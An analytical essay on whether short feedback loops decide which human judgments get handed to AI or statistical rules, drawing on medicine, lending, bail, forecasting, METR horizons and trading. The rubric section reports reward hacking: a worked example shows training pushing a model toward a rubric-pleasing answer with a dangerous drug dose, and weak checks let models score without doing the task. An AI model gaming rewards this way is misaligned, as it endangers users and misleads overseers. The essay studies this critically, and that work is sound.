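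The machine took five years to get approval from the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. According to the FDA's approval record (2013), the machine received expedited review in April 2008 and a favourable recommendation from an expert panel in May 2009, but was not approved until May 2013. The FDA rejected it in between, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to manage a patient who lost consciousness. The approval covered only adults in reasonably good health having one of two procedures.

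By mid-2015 only four hospitals were using Sedasys, according to Gizmodo Australia, and in March 2016 Johnson & Johnson withdrew it because of poor sales. Opposition from anaesthetists probably contributed, but the device had also been recalled in May 2015, in the FDA's most serious class, after some disinfecting methods damaged the plastic of the control unit (ICIJ, *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*).

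In air traffic control, a controller knows within minutes whether two aircraft have stayed far enough apart. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes the field as stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs of not modernising are enormous. They blame slow institutions and the difficulty of getting many parties to change together. A new system has to work with airlines and airports from the first day, and traffic can't stop while engineers install it.

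Radiology is a weaker example. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because radiologists are known to beat AI at any skill. But these projections, like other employment figures, don't show who makes the judgments.

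### Handover without fast feedback

Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 cases where statistical predictions about individuals are used to make decisions about them, including predictions of crime, insurance claims and child maltreatment. Most use regression, a technique many decades old, with a few hand-picked inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow adoption, since none of the cases involves the kind of model behind modern chatbots. If the question is who decides, though, it could equally be evidence of early adoption. A formula that sets someone's insurance premium displaces an underwriter's judgment as much as a language model would, and such formulas have spread in fields where results take months or years.

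Credit scoring is the clearest case. Loan officers used to interview applicants and judge their character. In the late 1950s, American lenders began adding up points for things like income and past debts instead, and software now approves or refuses many applications without human review. The widely used FICO score predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. A lender may wait two years to find out whether a decision was good, and much longer for some mortgages. Lenders nevertheless handed over these decisions decades before anyone let AI write software, which tests can check in seconds.

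Illinois began using statistical predictions about prisoners seeking parole in the 1930s, and many American judges now see a risk score before deciding on bail. But a judge or parole board usually still makes the decision.

Bail scores also have a feedback problem that waiting longer for outcomes doesn't solve. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge releases the 100 whose relatives come to court and promise to get them to the next hearing, and detains the others. Ten of those released fail to appear. A program trained on the court's records has only the files and the outcomes, so it estimates the risk for such defendants at 10% and recommends releasing all 200.

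If 40 of the 100 detained people would also have failed to appear, the true risk is 25%. Nobody can find this mistake in the records, because people in jail cannot miss a hearing. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a result. Hogarth's personnel manager had the same problem. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull point out that it can bias a program's predictions and makes it harder to measure whether the program discriminates.

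*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gets around part of the difficulty by using differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose one judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and another releases 80, and the court assigns cases more or less at random, so both judges see similar people. Researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released and let the program pick ten of them to detain. They know what happened to the remaining 80, because the lenient judge released them all, and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released. This method only works for programs that detain more people than the lenient judge does, so it can't show what would happen if a program released people whom every judge detains.

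Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, use these differences between judges, along with other methods, to estimate how much a program could improve bail decisions. In one simulation, the program cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They still find large gains when they allow for judges caring about things other than the outcome the program predicts, such as violent crime or racial inequality. These gains are simulated, though, and no court has handed its decisions over to the program.

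*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes another approach, which helps fill in the missing results by using cases in which experts consistently agree. That seems sensible if the experts are right, but if they all share a mistake, the program will learn it.

### Why slow fields might gain the most

People have long argued that a program could outdo judges. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between professionals' predictions and simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would reoffend or do well in training. The rules did at least as well in all but one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the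 method of analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals were substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experienced professionals did no better against the rules.

Rules can beat professional judgment partly because a rule always gives the same answer to the same case, while a person may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Another reason may be that experts need good feedback to become skilled, as Kahneman and Klein argue. If so, rules would most easily beat the professionals with the worst feedback, and society might gain most from automating the work that, on the feedback view, would be automated last.

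Building the rule still requires outcome data, but perhaps not much. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that rules giving every cue equal weight also often beat experts. To build such a rule, someone needs to know only which cues matter and whether each one raises or lowers the risk. That is much less than reinforcement learning requires, although testing the rule still takes real outcomes.

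Meehl also described how a formula can fail. It may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. The relatives in the bail example are a similar case. People are right to overrule a formula when they know something important that it leaves out, but they may do so far too often, because nearly every case has some unusual detail.

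### Why clinics resisted and lenders did not

A simple calculation shows how stakes and feedback interact. Suppose a system saves s per case and a serious error costs L. The savings then pay for at most one extra serious error in every L/s cases. If errors occur at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is about e^(−nr), which falls to 5% when nr is about 3. To be reasonably sure that the system is safe enough, a buyer therefore needs about

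n ≈ 3L/s

cases without a serious error. Sedasys saved about $1,800 per procedure. If a death costs $5 million, the machine could cause at most one extra death in about 2,800 procedures, and it would take some 8,300 procedures without a death to rule out a higher rate.

A lender doesn't necessarily need fewer cases than a clinic. Suppose software saves $50 per application and a bad loan costs $5,000, so the lender breaks even if defaults rise by one percentage point. If 5% of loans normally default, Lehr's rule gives about 7,600 loans per arm. But a lender may already have these loans in its files and can test a new scoring rule on them in an afternoon. A clinic has to sedate thousands of real patients, because its files can't show how past patients would have fared with the machine when an anaesthetist was looking after them.

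Lenders also had stronger financial reasons to automate than clinics did, and faced fewer legal obstacles. A bank that needs fewer loan officers keeps the savings and bears most of its own losses. In the United States, anaesthetists often bill separately from the clinic, so much of the saving from Sedasys would have gone to insurers or patients, while the clinic risked being sued. Anaesthetists also had a national society that could argue their case before the FDA, whereas loan officers worked for the companies that wanted to replace them. A medical device needs permission before anyone can sell it, but American fair-lending rules have expressly allowed statistically sound credit scoring since the 1970s.

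Victims are also easier to see in a clinic, where people notice if a patient stops breathing. Someone whom a bank wrongly refuses credit may never learn of the mistake, and neither will the bank. Poor feedback may therefore have made credit scoring easier to adopt by hiding some of its errors, which is roughly the opposite of what the feedback view predicts.

### How well the feedback view can answer

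Supporters of the feedback view can explain much of this. Driving gives plenty of feedback on small errors but very little on fatal ones. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive some 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% sure that it was safer than human drivers. For the crashes the Insurance Institute counted, about 740,000 miles without a crash would be enough. Waymo has only recently driven enough miles, 271 million, to allow a comparison on deaths, and the comparison is still rough because its cars drive on a different mix of roads from most people. The feedback view predicts a late handover in driving because feedback is slow on the outcome people care about most.

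This reply weakens driving as a counterexample, but it implies that stakes determine which feedback matters. If a crash did no more harm than a lost game of chess, nobody would need to wait for statistics on deaths. The freeway ban is harder to explain as a lack of feedback. The mistakes were immediately visible and had happened before, and the state acted because they endangered workers. A supporter of the feedback view could answer that the feedback correctly showed that Waymo's cars weren't ready for construction zones, but the regulator's tolerance for risk still determined the response.

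The reply also works fairly well for Sedasys, since deaths under routine sedation are rare. But it doesn't explain the opposition from anaesthetists or the mismatch between who saved money and who took the risk. A recall and a narrow approval may also have contributed, and one failed product isn't enough to show how much each of these mattered.

The reply is weaker against the example of air traffic control. Controllers use simulators and get quick feedback on how far apart aircraft are. The obstacle to modernising is mostly organisational, and a country usually has only one air traffic authority, so no competitor can force it to modernise. But the example is mainly about old equipment, and much of the equipment controllers lack would help them without replacing their judgment. The example is therefore only indirect evidence about when people hand over decisions.

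The feedback view can explain credit scoring. Lenders have records of millions of loans whose outcomes they already know, so they can train and test a rule without waiting, much as ECMWF did with past weather. This supports the idea that scored results matter, but not that loop length does, since a field with a two-year delay and a large archive may suit automation better than one with a one-day delay and no records. Delay matters again when conditions change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lenders relied on data from years of rising house prices, and many learned that it no longer applied only after they had made the loans.

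Judges still decide bail and parole, where feedback is poor and the stakes are high. Both views would predict this, so these cases don't help to choose between them.

The cases that Meehl and Grove studied are the hardest for the feedback view to explain. The outcomes were known, many studies compared the rules' accuracy with that of professionals, and the rules were simple enough to work out with pencil and paper. Seventy years after Meehl's work, psychologists and psychiatrists still make most of these judgments themselves.

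## The view that the order will not last

Both views so far depend on slow, unscored work staying with people long enough for the order to matter. Some forecasters doubt that it will. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI goes from expert coding to outperforming people at nearly everything within about a year, which would leave little time between the first work AI takes over and the last.

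The case for a short gap has two parts. Developers can replace a slow or missing result with a quick substitute and train AI on that. Skills that AI gains on scored tasks may also carry over to unscored ones.

### Rubrics

Much of what people ask of AI, such as medical advice or a policy report, has no answer key. One substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria with a weight for each. The model in training (the policy) writes an answer, a second model (the grader) decides which criteria it meets, and the reward is the weighted sum

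r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights add up to 1. The policy typically writes several answers to the same question, and training shifts it towards those that scored above average. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, the pass/fail check familiar from maths and coding is the special case of a single criterion with a weight of 1. Developers can therefore keep the same kind of training and change only where the scores come from. Grading takes seconds, even for advice whose effects take years to appear.

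Experts can write the rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also describes methods for generating them automatically or inferring them from people's choices between pairs of answers.

There is some evidence of gains outside maths and code. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the best version of rubric-based training beat training on a single overall mark by up to about 30% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, written by doctors, so part of the gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that combined checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than using either alone.

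A rubric score is a proxy for quality, so a model can learn to raise it without improving its work. Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Before training, the model gives a short, correct answer. After training, it gives a long answer that mentions every item in the rubric but states a maximum dose of paracetamol that is twice the safe limit.

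| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer, lenient grader | Long answer, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care and says where to go | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks about kidney problems | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** | **0.8** |

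The long answer lists the symptoms but omits where to go, and the lenient grader gives it the point anyway. A strict grader lowers the reward to 0.8, which is still higher than the short answer's. The wrong dose doesn't reduce the reward, because no criterion covers it. Training would push the model towards the more dangerous answer even if the grader applied the rubric perfectly.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both problems in medicine and science. Training with weak graders raised scores a lot, but stronger graders didn't confirm the gains. The weak graders often gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or for something the answer only implied. Stronger graders reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Where the rubric left out important kinds of failure, graders using it rated the trained model higher than the original, while judges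 without it rated the original higher. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

A doctor can spot a wrong dose the same day and add a criterion for it to the rubric. In a slow-feedback domain, a mistake might take ten years to show, and until then nobody would know that the rubric needed a criterion for it.

### Learned judges and past questions

A learned judge does without the list. Developers collect many pairs of answers, ask people which of each pair is better, and train a model to give each answer a number s, so that

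P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

fits the choices people made. If A's number is higher by 1, the judge expects 73% of people to prefer A. The number then serves as the reward. This could help with qualities that people recognise but can't easily write down, such as whether a website is pleasant to use, which Brooker expected to hold AI back.

But the judge learns what people like when they read an answer, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Hogarth's typhoid doctor would have sincerely preferred answers that recommended feeling the patient's tongue. A learned judge makes feedback faster and more plentiful, but its judgments can't reflect more knowledge of long-term results than the people who trained it had, unless some of its training data comes from real outcomes.

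Training on past questions uses real outcomes. The model estimates the probability that, say, a government would still be in office a year later, and a program compares the estimate with what happened. One common penalty is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster gets the lowest penalty on average by giving its true estimate. Because the outcome is already known, the program can score a one-year forecast immediately. Lenders and ECMWF used their archives in much the same way.

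Unlike a credit score, a language model may have been trained on text that contains the answer to a forecasting question. If that text reports who won an election, a question about the election teaches the model nothing about forecasting. Developers therefore have to choose events that happened after the training text ends. If the text ends a year ago, no question can cover more than a year. Training a model to make ten-year forecasts would mean leaving out everything written since 2016, which would leave far less text to learn from.

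Forecasts also differ from decisions, because records show what happened after a government raised a tax but not what would have happened if it hadn't. Using past questions can therefore remove the delay in feedback, but not the problem of tracing outcomes to decisions.

### Partial credit for long tasks

The difficulty with long tasks is often that a pass/fail result gives so little information about the attempt. Suppose a task has twelve checks and the system passes each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. It passes all twelve in only 1.4% of attempts. If its success rate on each check improves to 75%, that figure rises to 3.2%, and by Lehr's rule, detecting the difference takes about 1,100 attempts by each version. The average number of checks passed rises from 8.4 to 9, and detecting that difference takes only about 106 attempts by each version. Real checks tend to fail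 together, which reduces the advantage of counting them.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work at a command line, sometimes for more than 300 steps per task. A typical task might be to find which of hundreds of code changes caused a fault, repair the fault and prove that the repair works. One batch of attempts used hundreds of hours of computing. Their first run with pass/fail rewards never beat the model it started from. They then rewarded the number of checks passed, and the share of tasks the model fully solved on a separate test rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

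A second network, the critic, learned to estimate the final score partway through a task, which spread the credit over the steps. Dwarkesh Patel said developers had struggled to make this and other methods work. Partial credit may not explain the whole gain, because the successful run also had carefully selected tasks and several fixes that kept training stable. Two other refinements to the reward failed. Yang and colleagues also had to remove tasks with weak checks, since a model could collect points on those without doing the job.

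This is good evidence that long tasks don't need equally long feedback loops. It is much weaker evidence about domains where feedback is slow, because all the checks ran on a computer as soon as the attempt ended. The closest equivalent in policy is an early indicator, such as next year's exam results, which is useful only if it tracks the long-term result people care about.

### How carry-over could close the gap

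All of these substitutes need someone to build a score for each kind of work, which wouldn't be necessary if skills carried over from scored work to slow work. Both require many of the same skills, such as finding relevant facts, planning, and noticing that an approach has failed. If AI learns these skills from coding, it might become a competent policy adviser without any feedback on whether policies succeed.

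The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then has an AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. (Ho's extrapolation to higher success rates is the case where β is 1.) An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance at every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed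 results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In January, METR had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because measurements from its previous set were unreliable above 16 hours.

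The 27-hour horizon is less certain than the doubling time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. In the same reanalysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

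Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but difficulty rises almost regularly with length for the longer tasks that matter now.

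Fast growth makes even large gaps between domains short-lived, provided every domain improves at the same rate. If the horizon in one domain is k times shorter than in coding, and both double every d months, the slower domain lags by

d × log₂ k

months. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. With a 3.6-month doubling time, that is a lag of only 19 to 24 months. A thousandfold gap would be a lag of three years. METR did find similar exponential trends in several domains, which is probably the best evidence for this argument. The domains still had tasks that METR could score, however, so the trends don't show that unscored work improves at the same rate.

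### Does it carry over?

METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. According to Faisal, OpenAI said in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on tasks in METR's original set.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this difference with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes in OpenAI and nine in Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

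That could be because skills carry over poorly, or because employees give better models harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Still, going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour day takes about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace and three years at half that pace. The gap would last for decades only if progress on real work slowed down much more than this.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgment more directly, on tasks related to AI research that have no checkable answer. In one task, models designed new evaluations (tests of AI systems) for METR's own research, and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Faisal agrees that none was good enough to use, but adds that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the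 bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". The two accounts are consistent if a design can clear METR's bar by showing some promise, without being good enough to use.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a problem for substitutes as well as for carry-over, since a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones would be a poor judge for training other models.

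These results look more like a lag than a permanent barrier. Going from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year is substantial progress. But METR has only a few judgment tasks, and a couple of ratings a year apart are too few to show how fast models are improving. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 with rubrics on similar work, which would make the improvement evidence for substitutes rather than carry-over.

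The tasks also test only part of what slow domains require. They lack an objective score, but an experienced researcher can read a proposed evaluation and form an opinion of it the same day. It might take months to learn whether the evaluation would have predicted anything important about AI systems, and METR's staff didn't wait for that. Designing evaluations is also close to the coding and research that AI companies train their models on, so the results could carry over less well to diplomacy or school reform.

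### Where the three views part

The disagreement is over three points, one of which is whether loop length matters apart from the properties that usually accompany it. Fast feedback also tends to be frequent and objective, and Wei and Karpathy mostly treat these properties together. Credit scoring suggests that a long delay matters little when there is a large archive of past outcomes, and those who expect the gap to close think rubrics and judges can substitute for such an archive. Studying tasks whose results are exact but late, or quick but subjective, would help show which property matters.

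Another question is whether firms will hand decisions to AI before its performance has been measured. On the feedback view, buyers will want a track record first. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hand over slow-feedback decisions without one. Psychologists kept making most of their judgments themselves even after statistical rules had a track record. For the order to disappear quickly, AI has to become good at work with slow feedback, and institutions have to accept its skill at other tasks as a reason to trust it.

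How long the order lasts also depends on how far skills carry over from scored to unscored work. If AI improves at similar rates on both, a hundredfold gap lasts about two years, and the order has little practical importance. If AI improves much more slowly on unscored work, the gap widens. Long after coding is fully automated, people may still be making the decisions with slow feedback themselves, or handing them to AI without knowing whether it makes them well.

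## Trading, from market-making to long-term investing

Finance is a good place to test whether feedback loop length matters apart from the properties that usually come with it. Nearly everyone in the industry measures success in money, and laws and incentives differ less across finance than they do between, say, medicine and lending. But the time a decision takes to show a profit or loss ranges from seconds to ten years.

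### How a market-making program works

A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell the same stock and earns the difference between the two prices. If it bids $49.99 and asks $50.01, and both orders go through, it earns the two-cent spread on each share. But if only the buy order goes through, the firm can lose money on the shares it holds. With 1,000 unsold shares, it loses $1,000 if the price drops by a dollar.

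A market-making program repeats a short cycle. It reads the orders waiting on the exchange, estimates a fair price, adjusts that price for the shares it already holds, and posts a bid below it and an ask above it. When anything changes, it cancels both orders and starts again. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes a classic rule for the adjustment, which Avellaneda and Stoikov published in 2008:

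r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the midpoint between the best bid and ask, q is the number of shares the firm holds, γ is how much it dislikes risk, σ² is how much the price varies, and T − t is the time left in the trading period. If holding 1,000 shares lowers r by one cent, the program moves its quotes to $49.98 and $50.00, which attracts buyers, puts off sellers and so tends to shrink the holding.

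A market-making program's profit or loss on a share is known as soon as it sells the share. Menkveld (2011), in *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers*, studied one large firm that traded each leading Dutch share 1,397 times a day on average, or about once every 22 seconds. The firm made €0.88 per trade before other costs, earning €1.55 from the spread after fees and losing €0.68 on changes in the value of the shares it held. That €0.68 loss combined a gain of €0.45 on positions held for less than five seconds with a loss of €1.13 on longer ones. The loss on longer positions doesn't necessarily mean that the program was bad at longer horizons, since a market maker tends to be left holding shares that better-informed traders wanted to sell.

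### From the trading floor to programs

In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1% of the trading in the shares listed on it, mostly through people on its floor. By October 2009 its share was 25.1%, and the average time to complete a small order had fallen from 10.1 seconds to 0.7, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. The exchange's share fell partly because of competition from other exchanges, but those exchanges were also highly automated.

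High-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast programs to make many trades and hold positions only briefly, grew over the same years. The Brattle Group's *Trading at the speed of Light* (2011) puts it at under 10% of American share trades at the start of the decade and over 70% of volume by the end. Other estimates are lower. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* quotes a consultancy's figures of 61% for 2009 and 51% a few years later, and *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, by Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, puts it at almost half. The estimates differ partly because there is no agreed definition. By the time the pandemic closed the New York trading floor on 23 March 2020, people there mattered mainly at the open and the close, as the industry group SIFMA (2020) noted.

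Until 2003, a specialist on the exchange floor updated each share's best quote by hand. The exchange then automated the updates for different shares at different times, creating a natural experiment. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, used it to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes at the time. For large companies, algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, making it cheaper to buy and sell. A 2007 draft of the same study found no significant effect for smaller companies, though the method was less able to detect one there. The draft also found that those supplying the quotes earned more per trade, at least at first, perhaps because good new algorithms took time to build and faced little competition.

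The data didn't show which orders came from algorithms, so the study used the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume as a proxy. Among the largest companies, there was one message for every $7,000 of trading in early 2001 and one for every $1,100 by the end of 2005. Message traffic rose when automatic quotes gave programs quicker feedback on the state of the market. That fits the view that short feedback loops favor automation, but the rise could also have come from programs being able to act sooner on quicker information.

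### Speed of action or speed of feedback

Many early trading programs followed fixed rules written by people. Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula needs estimates of a few quantities, but it does not have to learn from profit and loss. Researchers had tried reinforcement learning in market-making by the early 2000s and are still developing it. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) tested their system in three simulated markets. Wei's and Karpathy's argument about training therefore explains little of the original handover from people to programs.

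Speed of action explains much more. According to Brattle, the time high-frequency firms needed to complete an order fell over the 2000s from several seconds to thousandths or millionths of a second. A person who takes a second to notice a price change will keep offering the old price, and a faster program will take it. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2011) found that the fastest firms in one large futures market earned the most, whether speed was measured in absolute terms or relative to rivals.

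Feedback could still have helped firms choose good rules and trust them. *The volume clock insights into the high frequency paradigm* uses a formula from fund management to explain why high-frequency firms can profit from very weak predictions:

S ≈ c√N

S is the return per unit of risk, c is the correlation between the forecasts and what happens, and N is the number of independent bets in a year. With a correlation of only 0.01 and 250,000 bets, S is 5. An investor who makes 25 bets a year would need a correlation of 1, which is perfect foresight, to do as well. (Real trades are rarely independent, so this flatters the high-frequency firm.)

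The same number determines how long it takes to tell skill from luck. A record usually needs about (2/S)² years before its average return is two standard errors above zero. That is two months at an S of 5 and 16 years at 0.5, a respectable figure for a stock picker. Menkveld's market maker had an S of 9.35, so its owners could have been fairly sure within about three weeks that it was making money.

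Programs already did most of the trading in NASDAQ-listed shares in the late 1990s, while people still traded most New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) shares by hand until October 2006. A market maker gets much the same feedback on either exchange. The difference came largely from rules and organisation. Rules protected the NYSE's manual quotes by restricting trades elsewhere at worse prices, even though a trader might wait many seconds for an answer from the floor. The SEC ended this protection for manual quotes in a regulation it adopted in 2005, and the NYSE began to offer fully automated trading the next year. Law seems to have delayed the handover to programs there by several years, as the rival view would predict.

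### Longer horizons

An investor who buys a share to hold for three months doesn't need to act within a millisecond, so longer horizons help to separate the two kinds of speed. The table gives rough figures, assuming an S of 1 for a good quantitative fund and 0.5 for a good discretionary one.

| | Usual holding period | Time to tell skill from luck | Who makes most decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Market-making** | Seconds to hours | Weeks | Programs |
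| **Quantitative funds** | Days to months | About 4 years | Programs, under models that people choose |
| **Discretionary funds** | Months to years | About 16 years | People |
| **Venture capital** | Often 5 to 10 years | Possibly longer than a career | People |

The order matches the feedback view's prediction. Quantitative funds are the most informative row because many of them let programs choose their trades despite having little need for extreme speed, so speed of action can't explain all of their automation. Algorithm-based hedge funds made about 27% of all share trades in 2017 and controlled more than 30% of hedge fund assets, according to figures that Dou, Goldstein and Ji presented in 2023.

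If a fund needs four years to prove itself, its feedback loop is not short. But such funds, like lenders, have historical records, and they can test a new rule on decades of prices in an afternoon. These tests are less reliable than they look, because a fund can try thousands of rules on the same prices. Of 1,000 worthless rules, about 23 will show returns at least two standard errors above zero by luck, and a fund that keeps only those will have an impressive simulated record.

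Venture capital lacks such an archive. Investors keep much of their data private, a fund may back only a few dozen companies, and one or two of them can produce most of the profit. But venture capital also differs from market-making in ways unrelated to feedback. Founders choose whose money to take, and investors often sit on the board and help hire managers. Somebody would still have to do that work even if a program picked companies perfectly.

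More short-term data may also make people worse at long-term judgments. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2024) examines what happens when analysts get new sources such as social media posts, which mostly help to predict the near future. In the paper's model, forecasters put less effort into the long term when short-term information becomes easier to get. Share analysts' real forecasts fitted this prediction, becoming more informative at short horizons and less informative at long ones. If AI mainly makes short-term information easier to get, it could weaken human judgment at long horizons without replacing it.

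There is little public evidence that AI was making long-horizon investment decisions on its own by 2026. Investment firms use language models to read company reports and prepare research, but only as advice for the people who make the decisions. In one of the clearer steps beyond this, the American firm Bridgewater opened a fund of about $2 billion in 2024 that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning, with staff overseeing it. One fund can't show much about the industry, and its results will take years to judge.

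Index funds fit the feedback view less well. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to each company's market value, and may hold them for decades. Nobody judges whether any of the companies is a good investment. By the end of 2023, American index funds held more money than funds whose managers pick shares, according to Morningstar. A fixed rule has therefore displaced a great deal of human judgment in long-term investing. Investors didn't need quick feedback on each purchase, because records covering thousands of managers showed that most did worse than the index after fees. This looks more like Meehl's statistical rules than like AI becoming good at choosing companies, and it works only because other people and programs still set the prices.

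### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every trade in those contracts to reconstruct what followed.

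The program began selling at 2:32 p.m. and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency firms and slower market makers bought some of them, but together they never held more than about 6,000. The high-frequency firms then sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

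Share prices took longer to stabilize. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, many of them for ordinary savers. The Dow Jones index fell roughly 1,000 points, its largest fall within a day up to that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. Most prices were close to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency firms' trading and prices didn't change during the crash. In a 2011 version of the study, they concluded that these firms had made the crash worse but had not triggered it. Each firm got excellent feedback on its own profits and almost none on whether the market could absorb its selling. The mutual fund's program had a worse problem because it aimed to sell a share of trading volume. Volume rises in a panic, so the program could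 sell faster as buyers were disappearing.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, failed in a different way on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted how much of an order was complete, and it never retested the old code. The new software's signal activated that code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it no longer tracked how much had been bought or sold.

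Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million, or around $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had feedback about the fault almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up in one account but couldn't tell where it was coming from. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers run the old code too. The people supervising the system took 45 minutes to stop the trading, which a simple automatic limit could have done in seconds.

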